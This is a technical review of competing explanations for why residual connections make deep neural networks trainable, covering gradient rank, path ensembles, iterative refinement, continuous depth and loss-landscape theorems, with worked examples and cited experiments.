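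The argument follows the variance of the running sum, which measures the size of its entries. Without normalisation, each branch at initialisation produces an output with the same variance as its input. Adding the two doubles the variance, so each branch contributes as much variance as everything before it, and the total grows as 2^ℓ after ℓ blocks. With batch normalisation, each branch receives an input of standard size and adds a variance of about 1. The total then grows only as ℓ, and the branch in block ℓ contributes 1/(ℓ + 1) of it. In effect, batch normalisation divides the branch by √ℓ. By block 99 the branch contributes only one percent of the variance, so the block is close to the identity.

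If this is the main benefit, a developer should be able to delete the normalisation layers and weaken the branches directly. De and Smith did so by multiplying each branch by a learnable number α. They trained networks of three depths on CIFAR-10, trying a range of learning rates for each. The table gives the best test accuracy, where d is the number of blocks and "failed" means that the accuracy never changed.

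| Residual network | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| With batch normalisation | 93.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| No normalisation, α starts at 1 | 93.0% | failed | failed |
| No normalisation, whole block divided by √2 | 92.4% | 88.9% | failed |
| No normalisation, α starts at 1/√d | 93.0% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| No normalisation, α starts at 0 | 93.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% |

Dividing the whole block by √2 cancels the doubling, so the signal stays a constant size, but the branch remains as strong as the skip. The 1,000-layer network still failed, so a steady forward signal is not enough. Balduzzi and colleagues' formulas had implied this three years earlier, because the same division keeps the gradients a constant size while their correlation still falls as (¾)^L. De and Smith also found that deep networks failed with batch normalisation on the skip path, where it does not weaken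 the branch relative to the skip.

This experiment removes the supposed cause and produces its effect in another way, so it is better evidence than most hindsight explanations have. It explains why normalisation helps residual networks, but not why a near-identity block is so much easier to train than an ordinary one. The explanation also doesn't cover plain networks, because it depends on the branch being weaker than the skip path, and plain networks have no skip path.

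### The rank of the gradient

A gradient can have a reasonable overall size and still have lost most of its information. Suppose a block with two inputs and two outputs multiplies one direction by 1.1 and the other by 0.9. After 50 such blocks, the factors are about 117 and 0.005, so in practice the gradient has only one direction left. These factors are the singular values of the Jacobian.

The ideal case is dynamical isometry, in which every singular value of the input–output Jacobian is close to 1. Everett (2026) explains in *Transforming Rank* why plain networks rarely achieve it. The weight matrices must be orthogonal, and the activation function must have a slope near 1 or −1 for almost all the values it receives. ReLU does not qualify because its slope is zero for half its inputs. A nearly linear function qualifies, but a network built from it can compute little more than a single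 layer can. The absolute value also qualifies, but it makes the network's representations of different inputs increasingly similar.

Outside these special cases, Everett argues, each layer loses some directions, and residual connections work by routing the gradient around the loss. To measure it, Everett uses the effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which the Jacobian still passes a signal. If p_k is the k-th singular value divided by the sum of them all, then

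effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k)

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2. In the example with factors of 1.1 and 0.9, the effective rank drops to about 1.44 after ten blocks and almost exactly 1 after fifty. Everett divides the effective rank by the width of the network, so a ratio of 1 means no loss.

Adding the identity restores rank because the identity passes every direction equally. If a branch keeps one of two directions and removes the other, it scales them by 1 and 0, and its effective rank is 1. Adding the skip connection changes these factors to 2 and 1, which raises the effective rank to about 1.9.

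Everett tested this on networks of 48 feedforward blocks with a width of 256 and random weights. Without skips, the rank collapsed. With a skip around every block, it declined smoothly and much more slowly. With a skip only at every fourth block, the rank fell through the blocks and jumped back up at each skip. This sawtooth pattern is the most direct evidence for the mechanism because it shows where rank disappears and where it returns.

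How much survives depends on the branch-to-skip ratio. If β is a number that multiplies the branch and J is the branch's Jacobian, then

r = ‖βJ‖ / ‖I‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the 48-block networks, reducing β from 1 to 1/√48, about 0.14, preserved nearly all the rank. More generally, Everett found that the rank at initialisation depends on the strength of the branches multiplied by √L, and begins to fall when this product is about 1. A network four times as deep therefore keeps the same rank if its branches are half as strong. The square root appears because the branches of a random network point in unrelated directions, so L contributions of equal size add up to only √L times one of them.

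### Pre-Norm, Post-Norm and the cost of weak branches

The same ratio explains the difference between Pre-Norm and Post-Norm. In a Pre-Norm network the residual stream grows roughly as √ℓ, much as De and Smith calculated for batch normalisation. Each branch receives a copy of the stream that the normalisation layer has shrunk back to standard size, so the branch's slopes with respect to the stream shrink too, and the ratio falls as 1/√ℓ. With weights at the usual scale, the 48th branch is about a fifth as strong as the first by Everett's formula. Later blocks therefore lose less and less rank, and the total loss levels off. Post-Norm resets the stream to standard size after every addition, so each branch stays as strong as the first and the rank keeps falling.

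Another possible cause of the rank collapse was the normalisation layer itself, since dividing a list of numbers by its own size removes one direction from the gradient. Everett ruled this out by computing the forward pass as usual but treating the divisor as a constant during backpropagation, which keeps every direction. The rank of the Post-Norm network collapsed just as before. The directions that normalisation removes accounted for at most 0.4% of the full rank.

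To test whether rank matters for learning, Everett trained networks of 12 to 384 blocks on CIFAR-10 with several scales of initial weights, and recorded the best accuracy over a range of learning rates. Every Pre-Norm network kept an effective rank above 0.2 times its width, and all of them trained. The Post-Norm networks failed at the combinations of depth and weight scale where their rank had collapsed. With weights at the usual scale, their accuracy fell to 18% at 192 blocks and was no better than guessing at 384. Where the rank had fallen only moderately, accuracy dropped by several percentage points, which is closer to what happened to the 34-layer plain network of 2015.

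With initial weights at half the usual scale, Post-Norm networks still reached at least 50% accuracy at every depth, but the largest learning rate that worked fell from 0.01 at 12 blocks to about 0.00003 at 384 blocks. This is consistent with Post-Norm transformers needing learning-rate warm-up.

Rank and trainability match well, but this does not prove that low rank causes the failures, because changing the scale of the weights or the placement of normalisation also changes other things. In one of Everett's experiments, the residual stream collapsed to an effective rank of about two in networks with a single weight matrix per branch, yet with Pre-Norm these networks still trained as well as others at depths of up to 1,000. This is the rank of the stream across many inputs, not the rank of the Jacobian, but it shows that a severe loss of rank can be harmless on CIFAR-10. Everett concedes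 that the task is too easy to show much beyond whether a network trains at all.

Sending the whole gradient along the skips would best preserve rank, but a block learns to work with other blocks through the part of the gradient that passes through their branches. Everett argues, by expanding the product of Jacobians into separate paths, that a network with very weak branches acts more like a collection of separate layers whose outputs are added together than like a deep network in which each layer builds on the last. Pre-Norm keeps its rank because its deep blocks change the stream so little, which also means they contribute little. Post-Norm blocks keep transforming the stream and losing rank.

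Some evidence from trained models supports this trade-off. Everett cites findings that removing a single deep layer from a Pre-Norm language model does little damage, and that many leading models leave their branches at full strength even though weaker ones would preserve more rank. But in one study Everett discusses, the transformers that learned to solve problems by combining steps instead of memorising answers were those with unusually small initial weights, and so the weakest branches, which is evidence against the trade-off. Everett measured rank directly but inferred the failure to compose from the lengths of the gradient's paths, and admits that nobody understands well how layers come to work together during training. The claim about rank is therefore much better supported than the claim about composition.

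### Telling the explanations apart

Balduzzi and colleagues, De and Smith, and Everett all advise keeping the branches weak relative to the skips, and more so in deeper networks. The success of that advice therefore can't show whose explanation is right. To find out, researchers need cases where the explanations lead to different predictions.

Deep linear networks are one such case. A linear network has the same slope at every input, so its gradients cannot shatter, and any difficulty in training it must have another cause. Multiplying many random matrices still concentrates the result in a few directions, so the rank collapses unless the matrices are orthogonal. Balduzzi and colleagues themselves cite work showing that linear networks of any depth can train when they start from orthogonal weights, as the theory of dynamical isometry would suggest.

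De and Smith's most specific prediction was that very deep networks can be trained without normalisation, and the results in their table match it. Shattering is the only one of these ideas that concerns disagreement between examples, so it implies that averaging over a batch should hurt deep plain networks in particular. Everett's theory makes a prediction about width that the others do not. ReLU switches off about half the hidden units in a branch, so the branch can pass every direction only if its hidden layer is at least twice as wide as its input. At exactly twice the width, some directions barely get through, and at four times they pass much more easily. This is a possible reason for the fourfold widening in Karpathy's small language model and many large ones, although developers settled on that number long before anyone proposed the reason.

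Most of this theory describes networks at initialisation, when the weights are random and independent. That independence makes it possible to calculate averages over the weights, but training destroys it. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to lessen during training and left the effect of shattering on learning as an open problem. Everett checked some of the assumptions in two sizes of GPT-2, an older language model. At initialisation, the Jacobians of different blocks were unrelated, as the theory requires. After training, they were weakly similar, with average correlations of 0.18 and 0.15, and their sum was about twice as large as the theory predicts for unrelated blocks. The stream also grew faster, which weakened the later branches further. The trained models still followed the theory's general pattern, but their values differed from its predictions.

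Direct evidence from trained networks is scarcer. *Force without transmission* (2026) describes networks of 9 to 11 million weights whose representations collapsed to a low rank after the experimenters weakened the skip connections. Adding a loss term that rewarded higher rank did not repair them. The term produced a strong corrective gradient, but almost none of it reached the attention weights in the blocks responsible. Strengthening the skips let the gradient through again and the rank recovered, but only once the skips were well above the strength at which the collapse had occurred. So residual connections can carry gradients that training needs long after initialisation. Even after the rank recovered, the loss did not return to the level of a healthy network, so the collapse had done damage that restoring the rank did not undo.

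## Residual networks as collections of short paths

The Jacobian of a residual network is a product of factors of the form (I + J). Expanding the product gives a sum with one term for every route a signal can take through the blocks. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) used this expansion to argue that very deep residual networks are trainable because most of the gradient travels along short routes.

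### Eight paths through three blocks

Suppose three blocks have branches that simply multiply their input by the numbers a, b and c. Each block adds its branch to its input, so the network multiplies x by

(1 + a)(1 + b)(1 + c) = 1 + a + b + c + ab + ac + bc + abc

Each of the eight terms is a path. The term ac, for example, goes through the first branch, skips the second and goes through the third. The length of a path is the number of branches it goes through, so there is one path of length 0, three of length 1, three of length 2 and one of length 3. A plain network with the same branches would have only the path abc.

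A network with L blocks has 2^L paths, because a path can take either the branch or the skip connection at each block. The number of paths of length k is L!/(k!(L − k)!), so most have a length near L/2. A 110-layer network with 54 blocks has about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ paths, and more than 95% of them go through 19 to 35 branches.

Real branches contain activation functions, which make them nonlinear. In the published reviews from NIPS (2016), where the paper appeared, one reviewer objected that the expansion is exact only for linear branches. For instance, a branch that computes max(0, z) returns 0 for the sum 2 + (−3), but it returns 2 and 0 for the separate parts, which add to 2. Another reviewer noted that the gradient is a sum over exponentially many paths. For any one input, the Jacobians are fixed matrices, so the algebra works with J₃J₁ in place of ac. The expansion therefore describes the gradient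 exactly but the output only loosely.

### Deleting and reordering trained blocks

Veit and colleagues tested whether the paths depend on one another by deleting a block from trained networks. They replaced x + f(x) with x, which removes half of the paths. In a plain network, deleting a layer breaks the only path.

"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" reports the effect of deleting parts of a 110-layer residual network and a 15-layer VGG-style plain network, both trained on CIFAR-10. Deleting any one layer of the plain network reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting one block of the residual network made no noticeable difference, except at the few blocks that change the size of the representation, where accuracy fell modestly. A 200-layer residual network trained on ImageNet gave similar results. The comparison is a little uneven, because one layer is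 a fifteenth of the plain network and one block is only a fifty-fourth of the residual network, but that difference can hardly explain why the plain network's accuracy fell to chance.

The error rose smoothly as more blocks were deleted. With ten blocks gone, only one path in 1,024 remained and the error was around 20%, compared with about 6% for an intact network. Deleting 20 blocks severely damaged performance. Veit and colleagues also swapped random pairs of blocks, so that some late processing happened before early processing, and the error again rose smoothly with the amount of reordering. They interpreted these gradual increases as a sign that the network behaves like an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged, because an ensemble also loses accuracy gradually as its members are removed.

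### The lengths that carry the gradient

Veit and colleagues then measured how much gradient travels along paths of each length in a trained network with 54 blocks. They picked k blocks at random, sent the gradient backward through the branches of those blocks and the skip connections of all the others, and recorded its size at the input. They did this 1,000 times for each k. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially as k increased.

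The total gradient carried by paths of a given length also depends on how many of them there are. Suppose every branch passes on a quarter of the gradient it receives. The 54 paths of length 1 then carry about 14 units in total, and the 96 billion paths of length 11 carry about 23,000. There are 2 × 10¹⁵ paths of length 27, but each carries so little gradient that their total is only about 0.1. Veit and colleagues multiplied their measurements for each length by the number of paths and found that nearly all the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 branches, or 10 to 34 layers, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

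This multiplication assumes that the gradients along different paths point the same way. If their directions were unrelated, the gradients would partly cancel, and the paths that contribute most would be even shorter. Everett avoided this assumption by summing the gradients along all paths of each length before measuring the total, and found that short paths also dominate in 48-block networks with random weights.

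On this account, residual connections avoid the vanishing gradient problem by providing short paths that carry the gradient to every block. The gradient still vanishes along the long paths. The short paths contain roughly as many layers as a plain network can have and still train tolerably well.

To check whether training needs the long paths, Veit and colleagues trained a 54-block network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active for each batch, so the average path passed through 11.5 branches. Its test error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for the same network trained normally, which is not a significant difference. Training evidently doesn't need the gradient from the longest paths. But the finished network still had all 54 blocks, so the experiment doesn't show that a shallow network would have done as well.

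*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) describes networks with several parallel branches in each block and about 1.7 million weights, as many as a 110-layer residual network. A 14-layer version with ten branches per block had a test error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, between the 6.61% and 6.37% of the two standard 110-layer designs. An 8-layer version with 23 branches per block did worse, at 7.37%, so most of the depth was dispensable on this task, but not all of it.

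### Iterative refinement

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) explained the deletion results differently in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*. They divide a network into stages, runs of blocks with the same width. The first block in a stage makes a rough estimate of a set of features, and each later block improves the estimate. Deleting a block therefore gives the next one a slightly worse estimate of the same features. In a plain network each layer computes new features, so after a deletion the next layer receives features it was not trained to use.

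If every block estimates the same features, the estimates should be right on average, so the mean difference between a feature partway through a stage and its final value should be zero. Greff and colleagues checked this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer ImageNet network. The mean difference was close to zero in three of the four stages, and the spread of the differences shrank from block to block. The shrinking spread is weak evidence, because a random walk's distance from its end point also tends to shrink as fewer steps remain.

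Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave refinement a more precise meaning. If h is the running sum and a block's output f(h) is small, then

loss with the block ≈ loss without it + f(h) · g

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h. If g = (0.5, −1) and f(h) = (−0.1, 0.2), the block changes the loss by −0.05 − 0.2 = −0.25. Training therefore favours outputs that point against g, and each block acts a little like a step of gradient descent on the activations instead of the weights.

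In trained networks, the outputs of all the blocks did point against the gradient on average, more strongly in later blocks. The cosine between output and gradient was only about −0.1 at the end of a 110-layer network, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. Even −0.1 would rarely arise by chance in a space of thousands of dimensions. In some designs, however, the first block changed the representation by up to twice its original size, and deleting it was catastrophic. Refinement therefore describes late blocks better than early ones.

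A procedure that refines an estimate should also tolerate extra steps. Jastrzębski and colleagues ran the last block of a trained network 20 more times, scaling down its output to keep the activations from exploding. Accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but there were only about 51 such images, and the overall test loss got worse.

### Continuous depth

A residual block also has the same form as a step of Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation on a computer. To solve dx/dt = f(x), the method repeatedly adds a small multiple of f(x) to x. For dx/dt = −x, starting at x = 1, the exact answer after one unit of time is 0.368. Euler's method gives 0.25 with two steps, 0.349 with ten and 0.366 with a hundred. On this view, adding layers to a residual network is like taking smaller steps along the same smooth curve.

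In *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2018), Chen, Rubanova and colleagues replaced the stack of residual blocks with a differential equation and let standard software decide how many times to evaluate it. On MNIST, their network had a test error of 0.42% with 220,000 weights, while a small residual network had 0.41% with 600,000. A differential equation can therefore replace residual blocks on an easy task, but this does not mean that ordinary residual networks approximate one.

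Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022) proved in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* that a residual network approaches a differential equation as it gets deeper only if its blocks change smoothly from one to the next. Suppose the weights alternate between 1 and −1, and each of N blocks adds the square of its weight divided by N. The network then adds 1 in total, but the equation obtained by drawing straight lines between the weights adds only 1/3, however large N is. Sander and colleagues also tried and failed to train a 101-layer ImageNet network by running the blocks backwards to recover earlier activations, a method that should work if the blocks follow a smooth curve.

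Whether trained weights vary smoothly across layers seems to depend on the activation function. In *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021) trained networks of up to about 10,000 layers. The weights changed gradually from layer to layer with tanh, a smooth activation function, but irregularly with ReLU. Neither set of weights scaled with depth as the usual differential equation requires.

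### A test that separates the three views

All three views explain why a network still works after losing one block, so telling them apart requires a test for which they predict different results. Suppose ten blocks together move a number from 0 to 10, and we delete the fourth.

Suppose ten blocks together change a value from 0 to about 10, and one block is removed. If the network is an ensemble, each block makes its own noisy estimate of the whole change and contributes a tenth of it. The other nine blocks contribute what they did before, so the result is about 9. If the blocks refine an estimate, each might remove half of the remaining error. Removing one leaves twice as much error for the later blocks, so they contribute twice as much as before, and the result is 9.98 instead of 9.99. If the blocks follow a smooth curve, removing one may also leave the result near 9, but neighbouring blocks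 make almost the same change, whereas in an ensemble their changes are mostly unrelated because the errors in their estimates are independent.

Researchers can measure how much the later blocks in a real network react when an earlier one is deleted, and the angle between the changes that neighbouring blocks make. A strong reaction favours the refinement view, and a small angle favours the continuous-depth view. The example simplifies all three views, and different parts of a network could behave differently.

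### Skipping layers in language models

Large language models can also tolerate having layers removed or reordered. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) cites work by Lad and colleagues in which models tolerated skipping a layer or swapping two neighbouring layers, except at the very beginning and end. It also cites Gromov and colleagues, who removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its MMLU score, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The model did lose its mathematical ability, so the number of layers that seem redundant depends on the test.

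Csordás and colleagues ran the deletion test described above on Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the output of every later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the first half had large effects on later layers, while skipping one in the second half had little effect on them, even though the second-half layers mattered just as much for the model's prediction. These later layers appear to contribute separately to the answer, as members of an ensemble would, rather than correct one another's errors. The results come mainly from ten school mathematics problems.

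The researchers also found that skipping a layer in the second half of the model for the early part of a text hardly changed the computations for the rest. They concluded that these layers adjust the probabilities of the next token and do not produce intermediate results that the model uses again.

Csordás and colleagues found that the depth of a transformer's important layers did not increase with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of steps needed to answer a question. One might expect harder problems to need more layers, since a transformer can build on an earlier result only in a later layer. They also fitted linear maps between the layers of a shallow and a deep Qwen model, and each layer matched best with the one at the same relative depth. The deeper model seemed to spread similar work over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*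 (2025) reports the same under-use of depth in models from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, including some trained for long reasoning.

Pre-Norm is part of the reason, because the growing residual stream leaves late layers with less influence. Training could compensate by giving late layers larger weights, but Csordás and colleagues point out that this is discouraged by weight decay, a penalty most developers use that pulls weights towards zero. Neither effect obviously explains why the layers' contributions dropped sharply near the middle of Llama, since the stream's growth alone would produce a gradual decline. Depth is still useful, since the deeper models among 132 openly available ones generally performed better, even after controlling for other measures of size.

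### Loss that falls as one over depth

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) argues that extra layers that mostly repeat similar work might still help by averaging out errors. If ℓ layers each estimate the same change with independent errors, the error of their average falls as 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so it falls as 1/ℓ. If the network instead follows a smooth curve, each step has an error of about 1/ℓ². These errors, if independent, add up to about 1/ℓ^1.5, and the loss falls as 1/ℓ³. Doubling the depth would therefore halve the depth-related part of the loss under averaging, but cut it to an eighth if the network follows a smooth curve.

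Liu and colleagues fitted a scaling law, a formula relating loss to model size and data, to about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained in 2022. Their formula had separate terms for width, depth and data. The depth exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3, close to the value of 1 that averaging implies and far from 3.

Their measurements inside models agree with this. In Pythia, a family of open language models, the average change made by a middle layer was roughly proportional to 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the model's number of layers. The changes made by neighbouring layers were only weakly related, which is evidence against the layers following a smooth curve. In the smaller model they examined most closely, the middle layers made similarly sized changes for 99.6% of tokens. The remaining 0.4%, usually the first tokens of documents, stopped changing early.

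An exponent of 1 in a language model could also come from a smooth process that has not finished training. Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks to imitate a 128-layer one. When the layers of the deep network had independent weights, the exponent was close to 1. When all its layers shared the same weights, so that it followed a smooth curve, the exponent approached 3, but only after long training, and it was still near 1 when training stopped if the target probabilities were sharply peaked. The weak relation between neighbouring changes is therefore better evidence against continuous depth than the exponent is. Liu and colleagues did not test iterative refinement separately, and they acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

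Different groups of layers can still do different jobs when averaging occurs. Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", one group of layers in a Pythia model seemed to retrieve facts about the Space Needle, and a later group seemed to extract "Seattle". Liu and colleagues suggest that averaging happens within these groups, and that extra depth makes the groups larger without adding new ones.

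### Shared weights and the meaning of "ensemble"

The paths of a residual network share weights, unlike the members of an ordinary ensemble, which are separate models trained independently. In a 54-block network, changing one branch alters half of the 1.8 × 10¹⁶ paths at once. Several NIPS reviewers thought the word "ensemble" was too strong, and one complained that the paper never defined it.

Another reviewer offered a simpler explanation of the deletion results. If each branch's output is small compared with the running sum, removing one makes little difference, whether or not the network resembles an ensemble. De and Smith's later work on batch normalisation gives a reason to expect small outputs in deep blocks. The reviewer also observed that the experiments could not rule out an "echo chamber", in which every member of the ensemble makes the same prediction and averaging achieves nothing.

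That possibility can be stated exactly. Suppose L layers make separate predictions and the network averages them. If A is the average squared error of one layer and C is the average product of two different layers' errors, then

loss = C + (A − C)/L

With A = 1 and C = 0.2, the loss is 1 for one layer, 0.4 for four and never less than 0.2. If all the layers make the same errors, C equals A and depth does not help. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for small transformers that had to find the two most relevant items in a list and average their labels. As depth increased, C and A − C both settled to constants, so the loss fell as 1/L towards a floor. But these models were designed so that every layer read the same fixed context and the output was an average. The experiment therefore explains how averaging produces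 the 1/L law, but is weaker evidence that ordinary language models work this way. Similar signs did appear when Peng and colleagues relaxed some of these simplifications.

A more basic objection is that deletion experiments test a network after training, whereas the degradation problem arises during training. The 15-layer VGG network trained successfully but failed when a single layer was removed, so robustness to deletion is not necessary for successful training. The run with 23 active blocks per batch is better evidence, because it changed the training. In *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, Littwin and Wolf (2016) argue on theoretical grounds that the paths that count are mostly shorter than half the network's depth at first and become longer as training proceeds. This suggests that path lengths matter most early on, since a residual network would be at its shallowest at initialisation,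 when a deep plain network's gradients are already in poor condition.

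## Residual connections and the shape of the loss

Other explanations concern the loss landscape, which is the loss as a surface over all possible weight settings. On this view, residual connections help by making that surface easier to descend with gradient descent.

The degradation problem already showed that what a network can represent is a separate matter from what training can find. Two layers with one weight each, and no activation functions, are enough to show how residual connections can change what training finds without changing what the network can represent:

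plain: y = w₂w₁x
residual: y = (1 + a₂)(1 + a₁)x

Both networks can multiply x by any number. Suppose the right answer is y = x, and the training input is 1. The plain network's loss is (w₂w₁ − 1)², and its slope with respect to w₁ is 2(w₂w₁ − 1)w₂. If both weights are zero, both slopes are zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights, although the loss is 1. The residual network with zero weights already has a loss of 0. The residual connections shift the loss surface without changing its shape, so the point where gradient descent gets stuck is now at a₁ = a₂ = −1, far from the small random weights where training usually starts.

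A critical point is a point where every slope of the loss is zero. It is a local minimum if no nearby point has a lower loss, and a global minimum if no point anywhere does. The plain network's bad point is a saddle, a critical point from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

The claim that residual connections improve the loss landscape has three versions. The connections might leave fewer bad critical points, make the loss surface smoother, or remove degenerate regions, where units duplicate each other or switch off and the surface becomes flat.

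### Critical points in deep linear networks

Hardt and Ma (2016), in *Identity Matters in Deep Learning*, extended the two-weight example to any depth and width. Their network has no activation functions and computes

ŷ = (I + A_ℓ) … (I + A₁)x

Hardt and Ma studied a linear residual network, in which layer i multiplies its input by I + Aᵢ. The network has to learn an unknown matrix R from noisy examples, and the loss is the squared error averaged over the whole data distribution. The spectral norm ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix A can stretch a vector. Hardt and Ma proved that, for any τ below 1, every critical point at which all the norms ‖Aᵢ‖ are at most τ is a global minimum.

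The proof is short. The gradient for layer i is

2(I + Aᵢ₊₁ᵀ) … (I + A_ℓᵀ) E Σ (I + A₁ᵀ) … (I + Aᵢ₋₁ᵀ)

where E is the difference between the network's overall matrix and R, and Σ describes how the inputs vary. A matrix with norm below 1 is too weak to cancel the identity, so no factor I + A can turn a non-zero vector into zero. If the inputs vary in every direction, the whole product is zero only when E is zero, which means that the network already matches R. In a plain network the factors are the weight matrices themselves, and setting them all to zero makes the gradient vanish whatever the error.

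Hardt and Ma also proved that, if R has a positive determinant and the network is deep enough, some global minimum has every norm at most (4π + 3γ)/ℓ, where γ measures how strongly R stretches or shrinks its inputs. Deeper networks can therefore use smaller corrections, but the bound guarantees a solution inside the region only when it falls below 1, which takes at least 13 layers even when γ = 0. The determinant condition excludes reflections, such as y = −x in one dimension. To learn that function, some factor 1 + a must be negative, which puts a below −1 and outside the region. Hardt and Ma avoid this problem by adding an extra dimension to the data.

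Neither theorem guarantees that gradient descent stays inside the region, as Hardt and Ma acknowledge. *Gradient descent with identity initialization efficiently learns positive definite linear transformations* (2018) proves that gradient descent converges for one class of targets.

The setting is far from a real network, because depth adds nothing to what a linear network can compute. Mathematicians already knew that plain linear networks have no bad local minima, so the improvement concerns saddle points. Hardt and Ma also built a nonlinear network on the same principle, using only residual convolutional layers and ReLU, with weights starting near zero and no batch normalisation. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 6.38%, about the same as the 6.43% of the original 110-layer residual network. This shows that starting near the identity works in practice, but does not test whether the critical points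 of such a network are global minima.

### Nonlinear networks

In *Are ResNets Provably Better than Linear Predictors?* (2018), Shamir proved that every local minimum of a network with one nonlinear residual block is at least as good as the best linear predictor. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie extended this to many blocks in *Are deep ResNets provably better than linear predictors?* (2019). They showed that, under two geometric conditions, every critical point is either at least as good as the best linear predictor or a saddle point where the loss curves downwards in some direction. Matching a linear predictor is a low standard for a deep network, since linear predictors are poor at tasks such as recognising photographs.

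Yun and colleagues also give an example in which a residual network beats a plain one. The best straight-line fit to the six points (0, −1), (1, 0), (2, 3), (3, 2), (4, 5) and (5, 6) has a mean squared error of 0.533. A plain network with one ReLU unit can do no better, while a residual network with one unit can get below 0.518. But this difference comes from what the networks can represent. The plain network's output must be flat on one side of its bend, whereas adding the input x lets the residual network's output slope on both sides.

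Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, separate the two effects cleanly. Their network takes in a single number and computes

f(x) = a₀x + b₀ + Σ aⱼ max(0, wⱼx + bⱼ)

The first two terms are an affine skip connection, which adds a straight line to the output. Each training example has a label of 1 or −1. The aim is to find the smallest weights, not counting those of the skip connection, for which label × output is at least 1 on every example.

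Suppose the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 have the labels 1, −1, 1 and −1. The best function joins these four points with straight lines, whose slopes are −2, 1 and −2. A unit with weights a and w contributes ½(a² + w²) to the total, which is at least |aw|, the size of the bend it makes. The function has two bends of size 3, so the lowest possible total is 6. A network without the skip connection can also reach 6, but training could stop at other settings of its weights, with totals of 7 and 11. These settings satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard first-order test for a minimum under constraints.

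Drabik and colleagues proved that adding the skip connection leaves the best functions unchanged and makes every KKT point a global minimum. The proof uses the identity

max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z

Reversing the direction a unit faces changes the output only by a straight line, which the skip connection can offset without increasing the loss. Because of this freedom, some small change can always improve a solution that is not optimal. The theorem holds for any number of examples if the labels switch at least three times and the switches are suitably placed around zero.

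A similar result covers a standard classification loss with a sufficiently weak penalty on large weights. Every stationary point that classifies all the training data correctly is then a global minimum. Drabik and colleagues checked this by training networks of several widths from 60 random starts per setting, using Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. Among the runs that classified all the data correctly, those with the skip connection reached the minimum or came close to it. Without the connection, the best runs reached it, but the average run usually ended well above it.

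The result partly holds with more than one input. In *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) studied a two-layer "student" network that learns to copy a "teacher" network, with normally distributed inputs and unlimited data. They assumed that the teacher's output weights are positive and that its units respond to directions lying in a single plane. Under these assumptions, a learned linear skip connection removes every bad local minimum at which the student's output weights are non-negative, provided the student is at least as wide as the teacher. Extra width cannot always replace the skip connection, because without it, one teacher with only three units produces a bad local minimum that persists however wide the student is.

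Both 2026 theorems concern networks with a single hidden layer and a connection from input to output. Such networks do not have the degradation problem, and Zimmermann and colleagues say that the effect on deep networks remains open. *On the loss landscape of a class of deep neural networks* (2018) does cover deep networks, but with skip connections from hidden units straight to the output. The loss has no bad valleys if there are at least as many of these connections as training examples. ImageNet would require 1.28 million such connections, and residual connections differ from them in running around blocks.

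### Two-dimensional slices

Even without bad critical points, a landscape can be slow to cross. The best-known evidence that residual connections make it smoother is a set of pictures. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and plotted the loss on a slice through the trained weights θ*:

L(θ* + αδ + βη)

Here δ and η are two random directions, and α and β are the coordinates of the plot.

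The lengths of the directions matter because multiplying the weights in one layer of a ReLU network by a positive number and dividing those in the next layer by the same number leaves the output unchanged. After its first gradient step, the four-weight network had w₁ = 0.9 and v₁ = 1.2. Changing these to 9 and 0.12 gives the same output for every input. But adding 0.1 to v₁ now changes the output at x = 2 by 1.8 instead of 0.18, so the same function looks ten times as sensitive. Li and colleagues corrected for this with filter normalisation. They rescaled each filter, the set of weights feeding one unit or image channel, in the random direction to the length of the matching filter in the trained network. A step of 0.1 then changes every filter by 10% of its length.

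At 20 layers, the slices looked similar with and without residual connections. At 56 layers, the plain network's surface was rough, with large regions where the gradient did not point towards the minimum, and at 110 layers it was rougher still. The residual networks kept a smooth basin, almost the same width and shape at 110 layers as at 20. Making the 56-layer plain network several times wider also removed the roughness, even without residual connections.

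Li and colleagues suggest that the shape of the loss explains which networks train. A randomly initialised network usually has a loss below 2.5, and the smooth basin of a residual network extends up to a loss of 4 or more, so training probably starts inside it. In a deep plain network the smooth region is shallower, and training would start in the rough part. This is a guess, because the pictures are slices centred on the network at the end of training and don't show where training starts. Li and colleagues also found that random slices capture almost none of the path that training takes.

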